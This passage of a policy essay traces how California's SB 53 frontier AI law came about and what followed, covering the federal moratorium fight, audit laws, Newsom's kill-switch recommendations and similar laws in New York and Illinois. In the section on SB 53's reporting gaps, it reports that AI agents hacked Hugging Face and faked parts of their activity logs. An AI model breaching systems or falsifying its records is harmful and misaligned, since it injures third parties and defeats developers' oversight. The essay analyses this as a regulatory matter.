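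Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. The Republican senators Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson were among the most determined. Some Republicans valued their own states' AI rules, and some disliked the threat to popular internet grants, Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports. Microsoft, Meta and Trump's technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks wanted the moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

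Cruz tried to save the moratorium by agreeing with Blackburn, who had worried about its effect on state laws on privacy and children's safety online, to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in proposing to remove the moratorium, and the Senate voted 99–1 to do so.

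That margin makes the senators look more united than they were. Only one of them voted to keep the moratorium, so nearly all its supporters must have voted to remove it, presumably because it was going to fail anyway. Frontier models were also not the main issue. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defends state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars. The vote is good evidence that senators in both parties disliked a blanket ban, but it gives little evidence of whether they wanted California to regulate OpenAI.

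### Did the vote clear the way for a stronger bill?

The vote did remove an immediate legal danger. Under the House text, California could have passed SB 53 but not enforced its rules for developers until 2035. Legislators might reasonably have decided that such a law was not worth a fight with the technology industry.

Wiener expanded the bill only after this danger had passed, so the vote may have encouraged him. But he had other reasons to act in early July. He had been waiting for the working group's final report, and an Assembly committee was due to hear the bill on 16 July. He would probably have published the new text at about the same time even if Congress had never discussed a moratorium.

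The threat of preemption did not stop New York's legislature from passing a frontier AI bill with much larger fines than SB 53's. It passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the moratorium was still before the US Senate. If the moratorium had passed, Wiener might still have gone ahead with SB 53 and hoped that a later Congress would repeal the moratorium, but he would have found it harder to ask for concessions from companies that expected never to face the law.

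It is harder to see how the show of bipartisan support would have helped SB 53. Democrats held large majorities in both houses of the California legislature, so Wiener did not need Republican votes. The final votes in the state Senate were also nearly the same for SB 53 as for SB 1047, though one might expect SB 53 to have done better if the events in Washington had made state regulation more respectable. SB 53 won more votes in the Assembly, but it was also a milder bill.

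Newsom signed SB 53 knowing that Congress might try again to block state AI laws. On 10 September 2025, three days before the legislature finished with the bill, Cruz had presented a new plan for federal AI policy. In it, he promised to "Prevent a Patchwork of Burdensome AI Regulation", probably by preempting state laws, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025).

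### Newsom's quarrel with Washington

The federal fight may have mattered more to Newsom than to the legislature. In June 2025, while the moratorium was still pending, his office announced that he had thanked the working group for its final report, under a title that began "As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws". Newsom was already using his experts' report to contrast California with the president before Wiener had added any transparency requirements to SB 53.

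This would have made a second veto more awkward. Newsom had accused Trump of trying to destroy state AI laws, and about three months later he would have been rejecting one himself. He could have explained that he was defending California's right to make such laws and simply disliked this one, and pointed to the AI bills he had signed in 2024, but critics could still have easily attacked the contradiction.

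Newsom had already raised federal inaction in his veto message, where he acknowledged that California might need to act alone. The moratorium gave him a much better occasion to make this argument, because Washington was now trying to stop states from acting while still failing to act itself.

His later behaviour fits this account. In the spring of 2026, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* described Newsom as a contender for the 2028 presidential nomination who was "positioning himself as the inverse of President Trump on AI". The article appeared months after he signed SB 53, so it can't show what he was thinking in September 2025. The title of the June announcement is better evidence, though still indirect, because a press office's choice of title may not reflect why Newsom signed the bill.

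If the contrast with Trump did help persuade Newsom, he would have had that motive even without SB 1047, because the moratorium was aimed at AI laws across the country. Reason counted nearly 100 state laws that the moratorium would have affected and nearly 1,000 more proposals. The federal fight could therefore help explain why Newsom was more willing to sign in 2025 than in 2024, which would leave less to be explained by his veto of SB 1047.

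The fight over the federal attempt to block state AI laws gave Governor Newsom a reason to sign some AI law, but he could have signed one other than SB 53. SB 53 became the obvious choice because, when he vetoed SB 1047, he promised legislation on frontier models and asked experts what it should contain.

### Did companies want a national model?

On 1 July, companies that wanted one set of rules for the whole country lost their best chance of getting it quickly. They might then have viewed SB 53 more favorably. If other states copied a mild California law, the result would be nearly as uniform as a federal law and much better for the companies than 50 different versions of SB 1047.

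Meta's behaviour fits this reasoning. It backed the moratorium, and by September it was calling SB 53 a step in the right direction. But a simpler explanation is that SB 53 lacked most of what Meta had disliked in SB 1047. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that it would have preferred a federal law but expected AI to advance before one passed. No other large developer came as close to giving federal inaction as a reason for supporting SB 53. OpenAI responded to the same situation by asking Newsom to let federal or European arrangements count as compliance.

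SB 53 contains a small version of what OpenAI wanted. The enacted text, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose rules for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule instead, though breaking that rule also violates SB 53.

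For example, a federal rule should qualify if it has the same definition of an incident as SB 53 and the same deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. A rule that gave developers 60 days to report everything almost certainly would not qualify, and companies would have to comply with both that rule and SB 53. The Office also does not have to designate anything, because the law provides only that it "may" do so.

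The clause covers only incident reports, though OpenAI had asked for much more. A developer that followed a federal rule would still have to publish its safety framework and risk summaries in California and respect SB 53's whistleblower protections. The clause also doesn't protect SB 53 from preemption, since Congress can displace a state law even if that law refers to federal rules. The drafters clearly expected that there might eventually be federal reporting rules. They could have expected that without the moratorium, because OpenAI and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce had already argued in 2024 that the federal government should handle these risks.

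Cruz's September plan also gives reason to doubt that companies accepted SB 53 as the best alternative to a federal law. A company that still hoped for preemption had good reason not to commit to a state bill, and most of the large developers did not endorse SB 53.

### Did the threat make SB 53 weaker?

The federal fight could also have hurt the bill. Wiener might have kept it modest to avoid giving Congress an example of state overreach, or waited to see whether California would be allowed to regulate AI at all.

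The dates only weakly support the idea that the federal attempt helped SB 53. Wiener chose the modest version of the bill in February 2025, before the House committee published the moratorium in May. He left it that way until July, but he had said he was waiting for the working group. After the moratorium failed, he strengthened the bill with his own amendments, and the Assembly privacy committee's amendments then strengthened it further.

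The cuts came in early September, when no moratorium was pending in Congress and Cruz had not yet presented his new plan. Fear of federal intervention may still have made Wiener more willing to compromise, since Congress is less likely to override a law that a few AI companies support, even reluctantly. But ordinary bargaining with the companies and the governor's office would also explain the cuts.

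### Did SB 53 become a federal model?

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, so later events cannot have caused him to sign it. They can only help us judge whether the law was a plausible national model and whether Congress or the president could undo it.

People began to treat SB 53 as a possible model for federal law almost at once. In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*. The group preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature had passed it, because that bill required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set standards, and complained that SB 53 was hard to update. Much of what the group wanted would bring a federal law closer to SB 1047.

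In the same month, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (2025), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Senate Majority Leader John Thune told Fox News that this was "controversial, as you know", and the bill passed without it. Trump then tried to act without Congress. Under his executive order of 11 December 2025, the Justice Department was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and states with "onerous" laws could lose some broadband money, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Cruz's moratorium had included a similar threat.

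An order like this can create difficulties for a state, but it cannot by itself cancel a state's law. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that preempting state AI laws generally requires an act of Congress. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, three weeks after the order.

The order also told Kratsios and Sacks to write a national policy that would preempt state laws. They produced a four-page framework in March 2026, and House Republican leaders supported it immediately, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). The framework proposed no new regulatory body.

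On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more serious proposal, a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The table compares SB 53 with the parts of the draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and IAPP's *A view from DC*.

| Provision | SB 53 | June 2026 federal draft |
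|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or injured, or property damage above $1 billion |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required |
| Risks from internal use | Covered in the published framework, with confidential summaries to the state as well | Covered in the published framework |
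| Third-party audits | None | Required for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per day |

The draft's thresholds and central duty are too similar to SB 53's to be accidental, and its drafters added tougher enforcement. A company that broke its obligations for 30 days could owe $30 million under the draft, but only $1 million under SB 53 if a court treated the lapse as one violation. The draft's audits build on an Illinois bill, SB 315, according to IAPP, so California was one of several models. They also resemble the audit requirement that SB 53 lost in September 2025.

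The same draft would have displaced much of SB 53. For three years, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though not laws about how people use them. eWeek reported that it spared generally applicable state laws and common-law remedies, so victims could still have sued for negligence. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft did not distinguish federalizing state laws from preempting them, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt all three.

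A federal copy of SB 53 would extend its rules to the whole country but take away California's power to improve them, at least for a while. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the preemption a "generational mistake". The Institute for Law & AI thought the draft was the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but wanted Congress to reject it in that form and pass a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

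In July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which revised the June draft's rules for frontier developers, narrowed its preemption, and added a new under secretary of commerce to receive reports of critical safety incidents. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a press release copied by Capitol Releases. The sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill still preempts state safeguards and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, so a federal law like this could leave employees worse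 off if it preempted those protections.

Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, its central idea was under discussion in the Senate, where Majority Leader Thune, Cruz and the senior Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating an AI bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care for AI developers and let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. Companies could challenge a block in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had published no text by 14 September 2026 and had not settled how much power the government should have. The resemblance to SB 1047 doesn't show that they were copying it, since duties of care are common in American law.

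Congress was still far from agreement the next day, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation.

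## Did each step become a floor for the next?

While Congress debated whether to override SB 53, California was preparing to make it stricter. By November 2026, Newsom was promoting independent safety tests and an emergency shutdown power, which resemble parts of SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Supporters of SB 53 could see this as a pattern in which each policy gain is hard to reverse and makes the next one easier. If they are right, a modest first law can achieve much more than its own provisions do.

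Increasingly strict measures are not enough to show that each one became a floor for the next, though. The same pattern would appear if a series of frightening incidents had pushed California's politicians to act, whatever laws they already had.

### What would hold the floor in place?

Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the ways a law changes later politics. Paul Pierson's *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993) distinguished the resources and incentives a policy creates from its effects on how people understand a problem. A pension scheme, for example, gives retired people an income to defend and may also lead them to see themselves as a group with shared interests.

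SB 53 could influence later policy through several groups. Officials at the Office of Emergency Services must receive incident reports, so they are the obvious people to question when something goes wrong. Developers have to pay for staff and procedures to comply, and repeal would not return that money. A company that has published a safety framework would be embarrassed to withdraw it. The groups that sponsored the bill have a law to defend, and organisations that audit AI models have reason to hope for more work.

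Policy feedback can also fail to protect a reform. In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik compared American reforms that lasted with others that decayed. Airline deregulation survived partly because airlines rebuilt their businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform removed many special tax breaks, but Congress gradually brought such breaks back. SB 53 looks fragile by that standard because it may not change developers' businesses enough to protect the law. It mostly requires large developers to publish the kind of material that several of them were already publishing.

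The ratchet is also a stronger claim than incrementalism, which Charles Lindblom defended in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that officials cannot work out the best policy in advance, so they make small changes to the existing one, see what goes wrong and correct it later. Those corrections can loosen a law as easily as tighten it. Yehezkel Dror replied in 1964 that this method suits problems that change slowly and policies that already work fairly well. Frontier AI changes quickly, and developers can release several new models before a legislature corrects a mistake in a law.

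If SB 53 is a floor, people who want to change California's AI law will take its duties for granted and argue about what to add. Later measures will also use it, for instance by amending its definitions or relying on the documents it requires, and will pass sooner or more easily as a result. Repealing, weakening or failing to enforce SB 53 would be evidence against its being a floor. So would signs that the later measures were already being developed before SB 53, or that legislators now think they have dealt with frontier AI.

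### The breach that SB 53 did not cover

The hack of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in the summer of 2026, was an early test of SB 53's reporting rules. AI agents, which are models that perform tasks with little supervision, carried out the hack. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

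SB 53 makes developers report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the hack injured nobody. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. But that category excludes deception during tests designed to bring it out, and it requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state did not treat the hack as reportable, though one could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they attacked a real company.

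Some of these limits came from the September 2025 amendments. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the result, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly privacy committee, complained more broadly at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". This is a serious problem for the ratchet account, because legislators cannot build much on a duty if they don't know whether companies are meeting it.

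SB 53 also produced little of the evidence about AI risks that its defenders, including Ziosi and her co-writers, wanted from it. Most of the evidence that alarmed California in 2026 came from other sources. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that their agents had breached.

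Outside researchers could investigate the Hugging Face hack only because OpenAI gave them access, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. A wider reporting duty might not have produced a better investigation. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) notes that state AI laws require reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep.

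Still, SB 53 gave the Assembly a reporting requirement to amend. A state official had to explain publicly why OpenAI had not owed California a report, and legislators could see which definition they needed to change. Without the law, they would first have had to argue about whether developers should report anything at all.

### Two laws about auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two bills on outside checks of AI systems. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a process for approving "independent verification organizations", which can assess models for safety risks. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a state registry of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

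These laws look like a natural next step after SB 53, which lost its audit requirement in 2025. They could ease the shortage of qualified auditors that worried the Assembly privacy committee, but they create little demand for auditors. A version of AB 1405 published by the California Legislature defines a covered audit as one that another state law requires, and SB 53 doesn't require any audits.

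AB 1405 already contained that definition in April 2025, three months before Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill, and McNerney had introduced SB 813 in February. The transparency law therefore cannot have inspired either bill, though it may have affected their later progress.

The Hugging Face hack did not inspire the two bills either. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a version of SB 813 from before the August hearing that would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The news may have helped both bills pass, but other legislators had been working on audits for well over a year. They started after SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, so it is a more plausible influence on them than SB 53.

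### The order and the recommendations

On 18 September Newsom set deadlines for carrying out the two new laws and asked for proposals that went beyond them. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the procedures for approving verification organisations. It also instructed the agency to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws by 16 November 2026, covering at least four subjects:

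- placing independent verification organisations inside large frontier developers to carry out audits;
- having outsiders verify the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works;
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the list of events that developers must report.

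The order did not itself require a kill switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes. Five days later Newsom named four advisers, none of whom had led the 2024 working group: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

The agency published its 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. The table's last column draws on the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and on *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story that the local site Lost Coast Outpost republished.

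| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Recommendations (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Annual audits | None required | Independent tests during training, development and deployment, by auditors whom the state licenses |
| Safety standards | Reasonable care | Each large developer writes its own framework | Baseline standards set by the state |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut models down | Not required | Developers must show that they can do so, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
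| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 48 hours for critical incidents |
| Whistleblowers | Included contractors | Mainly safety staff | Add contractors and former employees |
| Using AI to develop AI | No specific rule | No specific rule | Developers disclose the computing power they use for it, and the state can limit it |

The recommendations would restore much of what SB 53 had left out, and some go further than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to seek a court order, whereas the new proposal would let state officials order an emergency shutdown themselves. The baseline standards would apply to all AI companies, according to the governor's office. That would partly address Newsom's 2024 objection that SB 1047 covered only the largest models.

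The report also deals with a weakness in private auditing. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they check. The agency suggested that the state could assign auditors to companies and revoke the licences of auditors who were not independent enough. It also proposed a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, the public computing plan.

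SB 1047's duty of care and liability for harm have not returned. Neither the governor's summary nor CalMatters' list includes a new version of either. California is instead trying to use existing law. In the same week, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents.

The proposal would also give the state the power to limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, but would not itself impose a limit. The agency wrote that it did not recommend imposing one immediately. AI Special Session's *Newsom* web page calls on legislators to impose the limit now, arguing that the government may act too late if it waits until the danger is clear.

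None of these recommendations had become law by early December. Newsom said on 1 December that four legislators had drafted bills based on them and that he would issue another order the following week to help state agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). He wanted a special session so that new laws could take effect immediately. But a new legislature was due to be sworn in on 7 December, and the decision seemed likely to fall to Xavier Becerra, who succeeds him as governor in January.

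### Did the incidents do most of the work?

The simplest alternative to the explanation that each step became a floor for the next is that AI agents kept breaking into other organisations' systems and politicians responded. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, attributes Newsom's "change of tune" to growing public alarm. The CalMatters commentary *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026) similarly says that industry leaders began asking for guardrails after the cyberattack.

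The shutdown proposal supports this reading best. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which contained a shutdown requirement, and signed SB 53, which neither mentions a kill switch nor needs one to work. He asked for shutdown proposals only after AI agents had hacked companies. His order describes his recent actions as taking place "against the backdrop" of those hacks and apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons.

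The two proposals on verified reports and incident reporting depend much more on SB 53. An outside body can verify a company's required safety framework only if a law requires one. Likewise, Newsom could ask for a wider definition of critical safety incidents because SB 53 had already created a definition, a deadline and an office to receive the reports. In the order, he takes all of these as given and asks what to add, so he is treating SB 53 as a floor.

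California might have responded to the hacks even without SB 53. Legislators could have written a reporting law from scratch, perhaps quickly, given how widely the incident was publicised. SB 53 saved them some drafting and argument, and probably made the response more specific. But there is no good reason to think Newsom would have issued this order in September 2026 if the agents had stayed inside their test.

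Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) helps combine the two explanations. He found that sudden events change policy more readily when organised experts and advocates are prepared to use them. Congress had argued for years about oil spills before the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Californian advocates were similarly prepared in 2026. They had a law to amend, two bills on auditors close to passing, and the text of SB 1047.

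The federal government knew about the same incidents and still had no comprehensive AI law, so incidents alone are not enough to produce one. But this is not strong evidence of a ratchet, because California differs from the federal government in too many other ways, including its large Democratic majorities and a governor who gains politically from opposing Trump. New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, but comparing them with California would not show what a state without one would have done.

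The companies' behaviour is also mixed evidence. OpenAI backed stronger versions of SB 53 in New York and Illinois before it asked California for stricter rules. One might expect this from a company that already had to comply with one such law and wanted its competitors to face similar ones. But OpenAI asked California for stricter rules only after the hack.

Anthropic also changed its position. In 2024 it disliked letting the Attorney General seek court orders before any harm occurred. In October 2026 it told Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks, according to a Politico report cited in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026). SB 53 gives courts no such power, so the incidents are a more likely reason for the change than experience of complying with the law.

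### Can a vetoed bill be a floor?

Later steps can build on SB 53 because it is law, whereas no company ever had to comply with SB 1047 and no official had to enforce it. According to the California Legislature's text of the bill, SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency. That board never existed, and the agency took up frontier safety two years later through other laws and Newsom's order.

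SB 1047 did not become a floor, because Wiener's next bill was weaker. The July 2025 version of SB 53 did not become one either, because the final text was weaker still. Legislators can easily remove provisions from a bill before anyone depends on them.

The veto left Newsom with a public promise to work on legislation, which was awkward to reverse. His 2026 order briefly traces the history from the experts he convened in 2024 to SB 53 and then to the new measures, but it omits SB 1047, the bill he vetoed when he convened those experts. SB 1047 belongs in that history because it led to the promise and the expert group, though it was not a first layer of regulation.

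When CalMatters and Mission Local covered Newsom's response to the hacks, both reminded readers that he had vetoed SB 1047. Wiener, who believes the bill would have covered the OpenAI breach, told Mission Local that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". This made further inaction riskier for a governor expected to run for president. A defeated bill can put pressure on the person who defeated it if the danger it was meant to address turns out to be real. Unlike policy feedback, this pressure depends on later events, and it would have been much weaker in a year without incidents.

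The ratchet therefore does little to explain how SB 53 became law. It can begin only once officials and companies have a law to adapt to, which in California was after Newsom signed SB 53.

### Did the weaker law delay a stronger one?

Some supporters of strict regulation fear that a weak law could delay or prevent a stronger one rather than lead to it, because politicians could say they had already dealt with the problem. The working group raised a related concern in 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues warned that early policy choices can have lasting effects. If so, a bad choice could be as hard to reverse as a good one.

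Experiments on climate policy provide evidence for the fear. *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019), by David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein, reports six experiments. Participants became less supportive of a carbon tax when the researchers also offered a milder measure, which would enrol households in green energy plans by default. The researchers could remove this effect, partly by telling participants how little the milder measure would achieve.

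Newsom's office used SB 53 as critics had feared. On 10 August, the day of the Assembly hearing, the Governor of California (2026) listed the law among the steps that had made the state a leader in safe innovation. When Mission Local asked about the veto of SB 1047, Newsom's spokesperson Tara Gallegos replied that the question ignored SB 53 and that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

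Her last point is only partly true. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that the state may need further legislation if models from smaller companies become dangerous. But no state agency can widen the list of reportable incidents without a new law, and that part failed in 2026.

The legislature showed little sign of being satisfied. Bauer-Kahan's committee held another hearing on SB 53's results in late October, where she promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session, Leathley reported. The groups that had worked for SB 53 also kept campaigning. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project urged Newsom and the legislature to act on the November recommendations, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI audits, asked for a special session.

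California's experience counts against the fear that a weak law would end demand for a strict one. But a weak law may still delay that demand until people see its limits. Newsom called for stricter frontier rules only after the hacks had exposed SB 53's limits, much as the climate researchers made the milder measure less appealing by explaining how little it would do. Without the hacks, he might have kept citing the law as proof that California was ahead.

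California has lost time on audits. SB 1047 would have required them from 2026, while the state now has until May 2027 just to publish its procedures for approving verification organisations, and developers still don't have to use one. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by "about two years". But most of that delay comes from the 2024 veto. SB 53 added to it only if Newsom would otherwise have signed a stronger bill in 2025, and the removal of audits from SB 53 that September gives little reason to think he would have.

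Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Newsom, who signed it, are both leaving state government. Wiener won election to Congress in November, as The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports, and Newsom's term ends in January. Becerra has called the November report a starting point and promised to put independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. Unlike Newsom, he has no veto of SB 1047 on his record. If he and the new legislature pass only the wider reporting rules, which are the easiest to add to SB 53, the fear that a weak law crowds out a strong one will seem more justified than it does now.

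## Could SB 53 have passed without SB 1047?

The ratchet started too late to explain SB 53. The other explanations all have some evidence behind them, and most could be true at once. Several would have pushed California towards a law even if Wiener had never written SB 1047. One can separate them by checking for the evidence each should have left, and then asking how events might have gone if a single decision had been different.

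### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists who study a single event often use process tracing, which means working out what evidence there should be if a causal claim is true and then looking for it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) describes several kinds of test. A true claim has to pass a hoop test, so failing one eliminates the claim, but passing doesn't confirm it. Passing a smoking-gun test confirms the claim, while failing one weakens it only modestly, because a true claim may not leave such strong evidence behind.

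If Newsom's expert report shaped SB 53, Wiener must have written the transparency requirements after he could read the experts' advice. He did, so the claim passes a hoop test, meaning it meets a condition necessary for it to be true. It would have failed if he had published the same text in February 2025, before the draft report came out. But passing doesn't prove much, because the US Senate also rejected the moratorium on state AI laws before Wiener expanded his bill, and that vote could also explain the timing.

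The clearest evidence of the report's influence is the July clause on outside testers, which closely followed the report's advice and was more specific than anything Wiener had proposed before. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* also describes SB 53 as an attempt to write the report's recommendations into law, though it calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. The Center's advocacy arm had sponsored SB 1047 but not SB 53, so it had no credit to claim for the later bill.

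This establishes that the report shaped the bill, but not that Newsom needed the report to sign it. Process tracing also covers only what actually happened. California might have passed a similar law another way, and the best evidence about that comes from other states.

### New York had no defeat of its own

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a frontier AI bill, in June 2025, although no New York governor had vetoed an earlier one. A legislature can therefore pass such a bill without a previous veto in its own state. SB 1047 was still relevant, because Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's main author in the Assembly, had studied the California bill closely.

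Bores showed an early draft to MIT Technology Review, whose article Government Technology reprinted as *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*. "We focused a lot on what the feedback was for 1047," he said. His draft kept SB 1047's safety plans, outside audits and whistleblower protections, and it covered models above the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. It left out the state board, the public computing cluster and the shutdown requirement, which critics had attacked as a threat to open models. Bores told Pluribus News that the result was "a simplified and streamlined bill" about the same problem.

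New York therefore shows what a legislator could do with SB 1047 to learn from, not what would have happened without it. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and might have taken up the subject anyway, but his first draft would have looked different, and he would have had to discover the objections himself.

The RAISE Act was still stricter than SB 53 when it passed, because it banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing its text with California's instead of vetoing it, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*. One anonymous source complained that a law "always meant to be a floor" would "suddenly become the ceiling". After negotiations, Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The agreed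 version dropped the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new enforcement office. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the resulting law "harmonizes directly with existing rules".

New York's legislature passed its original bill before SB 53 contained any transparency requirements, so only the amendments to that bill built on SB 53. Wiener's office slightly oversimplifies this history in its press release *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, which describes New York as having built on SB 53.

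The psychological explanations don't apply to Hochul. She had not refused a frontier AI bill before, so she had no guilt to relieve and no concession to repay, yet she ended up signing nearly the same kind of law as Newsom. Perhaps governors of states with large technology industries prefer disclosure rules to a duty of care. But Hochul also had a finished California law to copy, which made compromise much easier. Without it, she might have vetoed the RAISE Act or signed something closer to SB 1047.

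### Illinois copied both bills

The clearest evidence of borrowing is an Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, which Representative Daniel Didech proposed in 2025. Its opening findings repeat SB 1047's almost word for word, with "Illinoisans" in place of "Californians" and education in place of wildfire forecasting. Its definition of an employee includes advisers who work on "covered models and covered model derivatives". Those terms come from SB 1047, and the Illinois bill neither defines them nor uses them anywhere else, so the definition was almost certainly copied from SB 1047.

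The duties in Didech's bill were closer to those in the later SB 53. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, publish a risk assessment every 90 days and pay for an annual audit. The maximum fine was $1 million. The bill created no new duty of care but listed what courts should consider when applying the existing one. It went back to the House Rules Committee on 11 April 2025, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB3506* (2025) page, and got no further.

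Didech had proposed a transparency bill more than two months before Newsom's experts published their final report, so the report was not the only way SB 1047 could have led to transparency bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly attributes the wider shift from liability to transparency in California, New York and Michigan to the controversy over SB 1047. If that is right, other legislators drew the same lesson from the fight as Wiener, some of them sooner.

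By 2026 Illinois legislators had a new model in SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* uses that law's terms, including "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". That bill stalled as well, but another with the same title, SB 315, became law on 6 July 2026. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that SB 315 passed the House unanimously and that only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the third state law on the same template, with mandatory annual audits as its most notable addition.

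Both states moved towards SB 53 between their first and final texts:

| Provision | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended | Illinois bill of 2025 | Illinois law of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
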